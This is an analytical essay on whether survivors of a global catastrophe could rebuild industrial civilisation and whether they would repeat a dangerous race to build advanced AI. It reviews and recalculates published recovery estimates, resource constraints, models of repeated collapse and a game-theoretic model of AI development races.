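The analogy may be too pessimistic. Survivors' descendants would know that engines, vaccines and aircraft were possible, which the people of Rome and Song China did not. One reader of the study argued that the slow part of history was working out what to invent, and estimated that people starting as hunter-gatherers could have industry again within about 200 years, taking a century to reach the level of ancient Athens and another to copy the machines and diagrams left behind. Another reader thought most collapsed societies would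 be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years. A third called that "incredibly optimistic", because so much cheap fuel and phosphate has been used up.

### How the estimate reaches 97%

Rodriguez starts from the wait between the beginning of farming societies and an industrial revolution, and her best guess for its average is 10,000 years. She models it with an exponential distribution, in which industrialisation is equally likely in every year until it happens. If the average wait is m, the probability that it has happened after t years is

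P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

With an average wait m of 10,000 years, 90% of histories have their industrial revolution between about 500 and 30,000 years after farming begins, which is the interval she gives. But she also says she chose the distribution so that industry appeared in 50% of histories. If our own wait was about 10,000 years, an average of 10,000 gives a 63% chance of industry by then, not 50%. A 50% chance would require an average of about 14,400 years, with an interval of roughly 740 to 43,000. This discrepancy is small compared with the effect of her pessimistic version, in which only 10% of histories would have industrialised as early as ours did and the average wait is about 90,000 years.

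She then shortens these waits to allow for what the survivors would inherit. Her factors are multipliers on the speed of the first industrialisation.

| What changes | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover materials and machines, less the resources already used up | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5–10 times |
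| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9–1 times |
| All of these together | 2.7–90 times |

Rodriguez rounds the total speed-up to between 3 and 90 times. (She writes in a footnote that she added the factors, but only multiplying them gives this range.) Her best guess for the wait becomes 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess 1,000 to 33,000. These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the speed-up, so the wait could still be much longer by chance. If the average wait were 33,000 years, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of waiting more than about 99,000.

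The largest factor has the weakest support. Rodriguez reasons that religions and political institutions can last for thousands of years, and that medieval Europe would have developed far faster if people had understood the scientific method. She calls the resulting estimate "very speculative", and it is hard to reconcile with her starting point, since people who had forgotten how to farm would presumably not have kept property law or experimental science. Without that factor, the combined speed-up ranges from about 0.5 to 9, so at the low end rebuilding would take longer than it did the first time. The pessimistic estimate of the wait would grow to around 165,000 years.

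The final step compares the wait with the risk of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike or a supervolcano, killing everyone first. Rodriguez uses the ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year that ÓhÉigeartaigh's survey also cites, based on the genus *Homo*. If the average wait for industry is m years and the yearly risk of extinction is 1/T, the chance that industry comes first is

T / (T + m)

A wait of 100 years gives 99.99%. A wait of 33,000 years gives

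870,000 / (870,000 + 33,000) ≈ 96%

Dividing 33,000 by 870,000 gives almost the same answer, a 3.8% chance of extinction before recovery. Rodriguez's published range for the chance of recovery is 97% to 99.99%. The lower figure matches a wait of 30,000 years, so she seems to have rounded the wait before the last step. The same formula reproduces most of the other results in her table.

Her other results vary much more. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" also makes the calculation for *Homo sapiens* alone, which has existed for at least 200,000 years. It puts the yearly risk almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. These ceilings are higher because a shorter record rules out less, and they make recovery look less likely.

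| Average wait for industry | Yearly risk 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 3,700 years | 79% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 33,000 years | 30% | 73% | 96% |
| 300,000 years | 4% | 22% | 74% |

All three risks are upper limits, so the true natural risk is probably lower, and the odds better, than the table suggests, at least for asteroids and volcanoes. The 300,000-year wait is roughly the whole history of *Homo sapiens*, and applies if people have to repeat all of it at the original speed.

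A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes industry will always return if people survive for long enough, so the only way to fail is to go extinct. If there is a 10% chance that something permanently prevents industry, such as a lack of fuel or a hotter climate, the probability of recovery cannot exceed 90%, even if the risk of extinction is zero. Rodriguez's 97% to 99.99% is therefore the chance that survivors would have enough time to rebuild, and MacAskill's "well over 95%" also depends on the judgement that a permanent obstacle is very unlikely.

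By the time Rodriguez published the second study, it no longer reflected her views. She had written it between October 2019 and April 2020, and released it as a rough draft more than two years later because other researchers were already building on it. She warned that parts of it were likely to be "substantially wrong". She had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years, but she did not give a new figure.

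### Recoveries after past disasters

The Black Death gives some reason for optimism. It killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans in the fourteenth century, but Europe kept its technology. With fewer workers and the same amount of land, the poor could demand better pay, and Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that the social position of the poor improved too. Historians disagree about how long these gains lasted, but Europe was doing reasonably well within a few hundred years.

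The Black Death left tools, animals, buildings and books in place, and many people to use them. Even at the highest estimate of its death toll, 4,000 people in a town of 10,000 would have survived. A catastrophe that killed 99.9% would leave ten. Ten people could not run a mill, a school and a smithy, and a community of a thousand would need the survivors of a hundred such towns. The Black Death is therefore relevant to MacAskill's case only if the survivors can first gather in one place.

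The fall of the western Roman Empire is a closer match in one respect, because institutions broke down as well. Population and farm output fell, and builders stopped using concrete for centuries, although Roman examples stood all around them. But the decline was gradual, the eastern half of the empire carried on, and civilisations elsewhere continued to thrive. Rodriguez argues that a global collapse would eventually come to look more like Rome's. Modern systems fail together because they depend on one another, but once they had failed, the survivors would live in separate groups again, and a harvest failure in one would no longer bring down the rest. This is a stronger reason to expect some groups to survive than to expect them to rebuild industry, since isolated groups could not trade for the ores, rubber or skills they lack.

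Hiroshima recovered much faster. Rodriguez writes that the atomic bomb destroyed 90% of the city's buildings and killed about a third of its people. Trains ran again by about the second day, telephones worked by the second or third, and the homes still standing had power within about a month. These repairs relied on a country that still had engineers, factories and a government, whereas after a global collapse nobody outside could send spare parts.

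After centuries of restricting foreign technology, Japan's rulers decided to modernise in the nineteenth century, when they saw foreign warships that could overpower them. They sent people to Europe to study its industries and bring back machines to take apart, and the country industrialised very quickly. One reader of Rodriguez's second study thought this kind of catch-up growth was a better guide to recovery than the slow original shift from farming to industry. Japan's engineers, however, could visit working factories and question the people who ran them. Survivors would have the machines and the manuals, but after a generation or two nobody alive would have seen the factories at work.

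## The case that rebuilding would stall or get harder each time

Survivors could have every manual and still lack the fuel, fertiliser or climate that the first industrial societies had. In a footnote to his book, MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with current natural resources, but below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. On those figures, using up the fuel at least doubles the risk of never recovering. The footnote appears in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* (2022), an essay by a writer who posts as Arepo on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Arepo thinks even the lower figure misses part of the problem, because a society that recovers can collapse again with fewer resources left.

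### Heat without fossil fuels

Lewis Dartnell, whose guide to rebuilding supplied Rodriguez's practical steps, worries more about energy than she does. In *Out of the Ashes*, a 2015 essay for the online magazine Aeon, he points out that people have already taken the oil that flows most easily and, particularly in Britain, much of the shallowest coal. He also distinguishes whether an industrial society could now run without fossil fuels from whether one could ever have developed without them. A farming society would have to build factories before it could make wind turbines. Dartnell's answer to whether it could industrialise without fossil fuels is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

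Generating electricity would be easier than producing heat for industry. Dartnell imagines people attaching generators to windmills and waterwheels, moving on to wind turbines and dams, and travelling by electric train and tram. But making iron, brick, cement, glass and artificial fertiliser requires high temperatures, and today coal, oil and gas supply most of that heat. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight can drive some industrial processes, but they need a sunny climate and have difficulty reaching the temperatures inside a blast furnace.

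That leaves wood. According to Dartnell, an acre of broadleaf trees in a climate like Britain's yields four to five tonnes of fuel a year, and willow or miscanthus grass could yield four times as much. Foresters can keep the supply going by coppicing, which means cutting trees that resprout from the stump, then cutting them again five to 15 years later. Dartnell reckons that a hectare of coppice gives as much energy in a year as five to 10 tonnes of coal. People in Britain were coppicing long before the Industrial Revolution, but it could not meet demand, because a growing population needs more farmland as well as more fuel, and Britain escaped that competition for land only by using coal.

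Britain mined about 50 million tonnes of coal in 1850. By his conversion, replacing it with wood would have taken 5 to 10 million hectares of coppice, or 22% to 43% of Great Britain. The world now burns nearly 9 billion tonnes of coal a year. Replacing that would take 0.9 to 1.8 billion hectares, compared with about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland worldwide.

A smaller population would have much less trouble finding enough land to grow its fuel. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* summarises Dartnell's best option as burning wood for heat and generating renewable electricity, which would work only if there were few enough people. Suppose the survivors' descendants numbered 800 million, as the world did when Britain began to industrialise, and each used as much energy as there is in 2.4 tonnes of coal, about what Britain burned per person in 1850. They would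 need 190 to 380 million hectares of coppice, less than a tenth of the area forest covers today. The world as a whole would have enough land, but towns could still run short while distant forests stood untouched, because wood is bulky to move and wild forest grows back more slowly than tended coppice.

Dartnell suggests that such a society would have to start in places like Scandinavia or Canada, where fast streams could drive generators and large forests could supply heat. He also points to Brazil, where blast furnaces burn charcoal from fast-growing eucalyptus to make pig iron (Lall 2015, *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*). Rodriguez adds that charcoal burns hotter than coal, and thinks it lost out during the Industrial Revolution because coal was easier to get. However, Brazil's plantations belong to an economy with diesel trucks, steel saws and factory-made fertiliser.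 They show that charcoal can make iron on an industrial scale, but not that a society could reach that scale on charcoal alone.

Leftover solar panels would help at first. Dartnell says a panel loses about 1% of its output each year, so the inherited ones would be useless after a few generations, and making new ones takes processes much like those for computer chips. But at a steady 1% loss, a panel would still give about 60% of its output after 50 years and 37% after a century. Failed cables and electronics or storm damage would probably put panels out of use sooner. When a reader of Arepo's essay suggested using leftover renewable equipment, Arepo replied that windmills, panels and reactors need constant maintenance and would mostly stop being useful within a couple of generations. Panels could therefore pump water and run workshops for the survivors and their children, but they would do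 little for descendants who industrialised centuries later.

### How much the first industrial revolution needed coal

Early steam engines wasted enormous amounts of fuel, and Dartnell also worries that without easily mined coal, people might never have run them long enough to improve them. He doubts that anyone could build an internal combustion engine, with its precisely fitted parts, without first learning on simpler steam engines.

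The history of English coal makes steam engines look less central, because people burned coal for heat long before they had steam engines. According to Soft Machines' blog post *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, coal use in England grew by about 1.7% a year between 1560 and 1800, a 57-fold increase, and coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century. This supports Dartnell's view that heat is the main difficulty. But coal overtook firewood worldwide only in the late nineteenth century, so most of the world still relied mainly on wood when the first countries had railways and telegraphs.

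Iron is the clearest case of coal letting an industry grow beyond what its woodland could supply. In 1709 Abraham Darby worked out how to smelt iron with coke, a purified form of coal. The Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the Industrial Revolution?* gives British iron output as 28,000 tonnes a year by the 1750s and 2.5 million by 1850, and concludes that this scale would have been impossible without coal.

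In *Coal Is the Wrong Materialism* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, Gregory Clark argues that coal did not start the Industrial Revolution, though he accepts that it shaped the later stages. He notes that the coalfields of Northumberland and Durham were as close to Amsterdam and Antwerp as to London, so the Dutch could have bought the same coal, yet they did not industrialise first. Matt Ridley disagrees in *Coal Sustained the Industrial Revolution*, arguing that without coal, shortages of labour, water and wood would have halted British growth in the mid-nineteenth century, as he thinks happened in Holland, Italy and China.

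Clark and Ridley could both be right, because Clark explains where the inventions came from and Ridley explains why growth continued. Survivors would inherit the inventions, so Clark's argument offers them little reassurance about fuel. Ridley's applies to them directly, since a society rebuilt on wood and muscle could grow for a century or two and then stop. Campop (2024), a Cambridge research group on population history, illustrates the limit on muscle power by comparing a horse, which can deliver one horsepower and only for a short time, with an ordinary family car, which has at least 100. Adding more horses to a team soon only lightens the load on each. Waterwheels and turbines can exceed that limit where there are suitable rivers.

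Rodriguez thinks there is still enough coal for a second industrial revolution. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, the world's largest coal mine, produced about 100 million tons, twice what Britain mined in 1850. It is a surface mine, so survivors would not need deep shafts.

This is less reassuring than it looks. Annual output measures how quickly a company with giant excavators can dig, but survivors with picks and carts would have to clear the same soil and rock to reach the coal. It also doesn't measure how much coal is left, and estimating how much survivors could reach by hand would require knowing the depth of each remaining seam and its distance from farmland and rivers. The coal is also in Wyoming, far from New Zealand or Australia, where Rodriguez thinks farming would be most likely to survive a nuclear winter.

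An AI catastrophe in the next few decades would leave more coal and oil in the ground than one a century later, because less would have been burned. Rodriguez says vehicles can run without oil, using alcohol made from crops or wood, or gas from a wood burner mounted on the vehicle, as many did in Europe during the world wars, but that the land needed to keep even one car running would be immense. Distilling the vapours from heated wood would also replace a few of the chemicals that now come from crude oil, including solvents and pitch.

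### Phosphorus, sulphur and metals

Every crop needs phosphorus, and no other element can replace it. Farmers now get most of their phosphorus from concentrated deposits of phosphate rock, and much of it then washes into lakes and oceans. Arepo thinks people could not recover it from there even with modern technology.

Estimates of how long the deposits will last vary widely. Rodriguez expects no serious limit on farming for several centuries. Arepo gives a very rough range of 260 to 1,390 years at current rates of use, and guesses that each civilisation might spend 100 to 200 years at roughly today's level. On those figures, the deposits would supply perhaps two to 14 civilisations. The least favourable combination, 260 years of supply and 200 years of use, would be enough for only 1.3 civilisations.

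All these figures assume that future people would use phosphate as fast as eight billion people do now. If 800 million people each used the same amount as people do today, it would last about ten times as long. Arepo's other doubt, that even the second civilisation might be unable to work the relatively poor ores that remain, is harder to answer. Bones and manure would probably be enough while most people farmed. The shortage would begin to matter when a rebuilt society had large cities to feed, so phosphorus is more likely to limit how far a society could grow than to prevent it from rebuilding.

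Sulphur is a smaller problem. Factories need it for sulphuric acid, which is used to make fertiliser and batteries. Miners have already taken most of the easily reached volcanic deposits. Rodriguez says survivors could roast pyrite, a common mineral, to get sulphur dioxide, but turning the gas into acid would require a good knowledge of chemistry.

Scrap metal would spare survivors from smelting ore at first, but the supply would shrink. Arepo expects that much of the metal in old vehicles and buildings would be in a form nobody could recover, and that recyclers would lose some of the rest each time they melted it down. The first rebuilding would therefore get more out of scrap than later ones.

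### A warmer climate

Rodriguez raised her estimate of the chance of permanent stagnation partly because of the possibility of extreme warming, which undermines what had looked like the safest part of her argument, that farming would return quickly. If farming became much harder than it was for the first farmers, their experience would no longer be a guide. She had other reasons for changing her mind, but says she lacked the time to write most of them up.

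A delay as long as the warming, which she expects to last hundreds of thousands of years, would also expose people to natural disasters. If nobody could farm for D years and the yearly risk of extinction were 1/T, the chance of surviving the delay would be

e^(−D/T)

Over a hypothetical delay of 200,000 years, humanity's chance of survival is 79% at the yearly extinction risk Rodriguez used, 1 in 870,000. It is 10% at the higher risk of 1 in 87,000, which is based on *Homo sapiens* alone. Both risks are upper limits, so the actual chance may be higher, but even 79% is far below her original range of 97% to 99.99%.

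Arepo is less worried about how long the warming would last and suggests that the excess carbon dioxide would have left the atmosphere after 10,000 years or more. Both views are partly right. The oceans take up most of a pulse of carbon dioxide within a few thousand years, and the slow weathering of rock removes the rest over hundreds of thousands of years. The remaining warming would depend on how much fossil fuel people had burned before the collapse, and the collapse itself would cut emissions sharply.

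Rodriguez does not give a temperature at which farming would fail. It might not fail everywhere for long, since a few million people could move towards the poles. Warming would stop recovery only if it left no sizeable region with good soil and reliable seasons, which would take much more than making today's farmland worse. The worry about warming is also in some tension with the worry about fuel, because the more coal the survivors found, the easier it would be to industrialise and the more they would warm the climate by burning it.

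### Arepo's models of repeated collapse

Rodriguez believes there are enough natural resources to rebuild once, or even a few times, but is much less sure about many times. Arepo's essay is an attempt to reason about many times. It sorts the possible conditions of civilisation into seven states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extinction | No valued life escapes before the Sun dies |
| Survival | The years or decades of struggle after an extreme catastrophe |
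| Preindustrial | Technology from before the first industrial revolution |
| Industrial | Factories, but no means of wrecking civilisation |
| Perils | Technology that can cause a collapse or something as bad as extinction |
| Multiplanetary | At least two self-sustaining settlements that could outlast each other |
| Interstellar | Self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems |

Arepo's model is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities of leading to each of the others. The aim is to reach the interstellar state, which Arepo treats as permanently safe. Recovering today's technology therefore only returns civilisation to Perils. Arepo counts misaligned AI among the things that could be as bad as extinction. An AI disaster that set technology back but left people free to rebuild would instead be a "milestone catastrophe", which returns civilisation to an earlier state.

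The cyclical model, the simplest version, gives every civilisation the same odds. The decay model lets the odds change with k, the number of milestone catastrophes so far. Arepo expects each civilisation to take the easiest resources first and thinks the odds of reaching the stars would tend to fall as k rises. They might fall smoothly or drop suddenly when a particular resource ran out, such as coal at the first rebuilding or phosphorus at the second or third. But Arepo allows that a society that remembered a collapse might be more careful with dangerous technology, which could even make the first few rebuilt civilisations safer than ours.

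An example with invented numbers gives an idea of how much the decay matters. Suppose that a civilisation has a 30% chance of reaching the interstellar state and that every failure is a collapse from which people recover. If the chance stays at 30%, humanity succeeds eventually, because it can keep trying. If the chance halves after each collapse, to 15%, then 7.5% and so on, the probability of ever succeeding is

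1 − (0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × …) ≈ 49%

however many attempts there are. The first three attempts account for 45 of those 49 percentage points.

Arepo describes such a civilisation as limited by the number of its attempts. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, treats humanity as limited by time, so rebuilding faster is valuable because it leaves longer before some natural disaster. If the number of attempts is the limit, conserving resources for later civilisations would be better than helping the next one rebuild quickly. Nuclear war would then be worse than an equally deadly pandemic, because it would destroy materials that several later civilisations could have used. If the odds fall only slowly, humanity might have hundreds of chances, and small harms that persist through all of them could add up. Arepo suggests accumulating diseases, toxic metals and orbital debris as examples, but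 is very unsure about each.

Arepo returned to the argument in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025), saying that later civilisations will inevitably have fewer easy resources and that this might dramatically reduce the chance of a flourishing future. A reader objected to the essay's comparison with an apple tree, arguing that if earlier people have eaten the low apples, it is harder to build tall ladders again, but once people have the ladders they can reach the rest. On this view, depletion makes recovery less likely but has much less effect on what happens afterwards.

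The objection would be right if scarcity ended when modern technology returned, but scarcity might instead make the dangerous period last longer. Arepo tries to capture this in a third, perils-focused model that counts progress through that period year by year. At Arepo's illustrative 0.2% yearly risk of a milestone catastrophe, an economic depression that set progress back by ten years would cut the chance of getting through safely by about 2%. At the same risk, a civilisation that needed 200 years to get through would have a 33% chance of another catastrophe, and one that needed 1,000 years because fuel and metals were expensive would have an 86% chance. Whether the ladder solves the problem therefore depends on how much scarcity would slow the rebuilt society, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

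The models have no measured inputs. Arepo published them as structures for others to criticise and planned to add probabilities later. The models also leave out how long each civilisation lasted and how long it took for the next one to arise, although forests would regrow in 10,000 years but might not in 500. Arepo admits that the models treat AI only crudely and would be misleading if something other than technology, such as a lasting world dictatorship or great success in AI safety, changed the risk.

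### Simulated collapses over 1,000 years

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, by Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, does put numbers on collapse and recovery. The simulated civilisation has a level of technology T and a stock of resources R. In every normal year, technology rises by a fixed amount r and the stock falls by a fixed amount δ:

T(next year) = T + r

R(next year) = R − δ

A collapse happens when the stock reaches zero, or earlier if a random disaster strikes. The disaster has a fixed probability h each year, and AI misalignment is one of the paper's examples. After a collapse, the civilisation keeps only a fraction of its technology and stays dormant for a set number of years. It then restarts with a fixed fraction of its original stock, called the recovery fraction.

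They ran these rules 200 times for each of ten imagined futures, varying most starting values slightly each time. The units of the resource stock are arbitrary.

| Scenario | Starting stock | Yearly use | Share of stock recovered | Yearly chance of disaster | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | 400 | 1.2 | 15% | 0.3% | Nearly 10 collapses |
| Wild West | 700 | 1.5 | 10% | 0.1% | Collapse in every run |
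| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 100% | 0 | No collapse |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 10% | 0 | 6.6 collapses, active 38% of the time |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 80% | 0.05% | No collapse in about two-thirds of runs, active 99% |
| Sword of Damocles | 1,600 | 1.0 | 25% | 0.5% | 4.5 collapses |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 20% | 0.1% | 7.5 collapses, active 57% |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 35% | 0 | 2 collapses, active 87% |
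| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 35% | 0 | 1.5 collapses, active 91% |
| Out of Eden | 2,700 | 0 | 100% | 0 | No collapse |

Seven of the ten futures collapse in every run, but the results depend mostly on the starting values, so they are weaker evidence that collapse is the normal outcome than they seem. Golden Age and Out of Eden cannot collapse because their people use up no resources and face no disasters. Living with the Land must collapse because its stock of 600 shrinks by 2.5 a year and runs out in 240 years.

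The rest of that scenario can be worked out by hand. After each collapse, the society stays dormant for 100 years and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. Over 1,000 years it is active for the first 240 and then for six stretches of 24, a total of 384 years, or 38%, which matches the simulation. The 38% is therefore only as reliable as the inputs, and Blanco and colleagues say that their values for collapse and recovery "are not based on empirical observation". They chose values to suit each story, partly from ideas about government. For instance, they assumed that centralised states keep more technology through a collapse and recover faster than states ruled by a small group.

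To find out which inputs matter most, they took the seven scenarios that always collapse and raised one value at a time from a low to a high setting. The rate of resource use and the recovery fraction made the biggest difference in six of them. The exception was Sword of Damocles, where a disaster strikes once every 200 years on average, long before the resources would run out, and the yearly chance of disaster matters most. Small changes near certain thresholds greatly increased the time a civilisation stayed active, while similar changes elsewhere did almost nothing. From this they suggest that using fewer resources may do at least as much to prevent collapse as reducing the risk of disasters.

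That conclusion follows partly from the simulation's rules. A simulated civilisation counts as active when it has resources left, so resources are bound to have a large influence on how long it is active. The size of each effect also depends on the range tested, and the rate of resource use ranged 25-fold, from 0.1 to 2.5. The fraction of technology that survives a collapse had a negligible effect, because technology in these simulations does not help people find resources or recover sooner. The paper acknowledges that in reality it would, through fusion power or asteroid mining, for example. Most of the case that survivors would rebuild depends on their knowledge and the machines they would inherit, neither of which can help them in the simulation.

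It also doesn't test whether each attempt would be harder than the last. Every recovery restores the same fraction of the original stock, so there is one large drop after the first collapse and no decline after that, whereas Arepo expects the odds to keep getting worse. The simulated societies always recover within about a century, while Rodriguez's estimates of recovery time range from 100 to 33,000 years.

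## The case that a rebuilt civilisation would repeat the race to AI

If the survivors' descendants found enough fuel and farmland to regain today's technology, they would also regain the ability to build advanced AI. The argument for expecting them to race each other to build it is that developers hurry because they have rivals, and that a collapse would wreck laboratories and data centres without removing the reasons for rivalry.

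### Whether people would build AI again

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture. He argues that funding decisions affect which capabilities come first, but that general progress eventually makes even the neglected ones so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

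The conjecture would be false if some physically possible capability stayed out of reach however long people worked on it. Advanced AI is very unlikely to be such a capability in a world that AI had already wrecked, because people there would have built it once before. The conjecture would also be false if people continued doing research but never developed one particular technology, as might happen with AI under a permanent ban.

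Bostrom makes no claim about timing, and allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen elsewhere or much later, or gradual invention might take its place. He adds that people who have a capability may use it in different ways, or not at all. The conjecture therefore gives a reason to expect that a rebuilt civilisation could build AI, but whether it would do so recklessly depends on its politics.

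### Conditions that a collapse would leave in place

Ten years later, Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, addressed the politics. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

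1. States cannot watch and stop their own people reliably enough to prevent almost every serious crime.
2. No authority can reliably solve problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Police forces and treaties would break down in a collapse, but the range of human motives would not change. The smaller population would reduce the risk, but less than proportionally. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an act of mass destruction whatever the penalty. That is over 8,000 people today, and would be over 800 in a population of 800 million. He thinks halving their number might cut the risk from weapons that individuals can use by only 5% or 10%, because estimates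 of how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation vary by several powers of ten.

He illustrates how the danger could return with an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In the worse version, society breaks into warring factions and declines until nobody can build a bomb. If the survivors remember how the bomb worked, the danger returns as soon as their descendants relearn how to make sheet glass and electric generators. If they forget, later physicists rediscover it. AI would return much later in a recovery than these bombs, since it needs chip factories and a lot of electricity, but the sequence would be the same.

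Competition between states is the condition most relevant to AI. Bostrom imagines that careful calculations in the 1940s had shown a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The leaders of the American bomb project would have wanted to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. He thinks a leading AI developer could face a similar choice between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who would take greater risks.

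Strict policing inside each country would not remove the choice to race other countries to AI. Bostrom suggests that stronger social control may have made wars between states worse, because the bloodiest ones depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and spreading propaganda. Recognising the danger would not be enough either. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, which Bostrom blames on the lack of any authority that could enforce a treaty. Nuclear history also gives some reason for hope, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although scholars disagree about how much of that was luck.

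Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Applying it to a rebuilt civilisation also requires assuming that people would again live under many rival governments when AI became possible. A recovery that took centuries might produce a different arrangement. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose rules on everyone else in an emergency would count as one.

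### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of the developer's choice. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

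Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, so if µ is small, a careless team can overtake a much more capable one.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the benefit is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The race settles where the benefit equals the cost:

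s = µ / (e × n)

If µ/(e × n) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n), so doubling either the number of teams (n) or their enmity (e) halves the level of safety.

In a second version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams give up more safety. In a third, every team knows every other team's capability. The leading team then only needs to remove the runner-up's incentive to overtake it, which it can do with a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is the size of its lead. If its lead is at least e, it can choose complete safety.

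The formulas for the three versions give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More competitors usually mean more danger, and the effect is large when taking risks greatly improves a team's chance of winning (µ = 1). In the middle row at µ = 5, however, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks there and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

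In the model, the race is also more dangerous when teams know more, and it is always safest when they know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state of ignorance when they wrote, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Descendants who found records of the first AI would have a better idea of both, so they would presumably lose some of that protection, although the records might also include warnings.

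The model is useful for finding out which changes to a rebuilt world would make a race less dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that a team that takes every precaution cannot fail, whereas real developers might do their best and still misjudge a system.

### What could weaken a second race

The case for a repeated race would be weakest if one power dominated. A team without rivals gains nothing by cutting safety, and a team with a very large lead can be careful and still finish first. Uneven recovery could create such a lead if one region had factories a century before anyone else. But latecomers could learn from the ruins and catch up faster than the countries that industrialised after Britain. Dominance could also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never be able to replace it.

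Slow economic growth could make a second race safer or more dangerous. It would leave more time to negotiate, and Bostrom stresses that international agreements can take decades. But Armstrong and colleagues describe teams repeatedly reducing their precautions slightly in response to one another, until the race settles at what may be a very dangerous level. A short race might end before safety had fallen that far. Slow growth would therefore help only if the rivals used the time to reach an agreement.

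Scarce energy would probably reduce the number of competitors, since few countries could spare the electricity to train a large system. It might also make resources matter more and corner-cutting matter less, which corresponds to a higher µ. If the first AI had little electricity to run on, it might change the world less, so losing to a rival would matter less.

Scarcity might also give countries more to fight over. Bostrom cites scholars who think conquest has become less profitable in modern economies, and that this has helped keep the peace. He imagines technologies that would make land and physical resources worth seizing again. A shortage of fuel and metals could have the same effect in a rebuilt world. In the simplest version of the racing model, safety depends on the number of competitors multiplied by their enmity towards each other, so a world with half as many competitors and twice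 as much enmity would be no safer.

### Sisyphus risk

MacAskill is confident that survivors would recover, and he considers what recovery would lead to in *Rerunning the Time of Perils*, a work in progress he posted online for comment. He told readers that he used AI for as much of the writing as he could and went from the basic idea to the draft in about a day.

His scenario begins after people have survived the arrival of superintelligence. A catastrophe then sets technology back at least 100 years, and their descendants have to build AI again. The cause could be an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, or a failed AI takeover that destroyed the power grid before people and loyal AIs defeated it. He also describes a slow route, in which a frightened public bans advanced AI while birth rates fall, and over centuries there are too few skilled people to keep complex industries going. He calls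 the extra existential risk from having to repeat the dangerous period "Sisyphus risk", after the figure in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill for ever.

Let p be first-run risk, the chance that one passage through the dangerous period ends in existential catastrophe. Let q be the chance of a catastrophic setback if it does not. Each run then has three possible endings:

| Ending | Probability |
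|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | p |
| Setback, followed by a rerun | (1 − p) × q |
| Lasting safety | (1 − p) × (1 − q) |

Let E be the chance that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe, however many runs it goes through. If every run is identical, people who suffer a setback are back where they started and face E again. So

E = p + (1 − p) × q × E

and collecting the terms in E gives

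E = p / (1 − (1 − p) × q)

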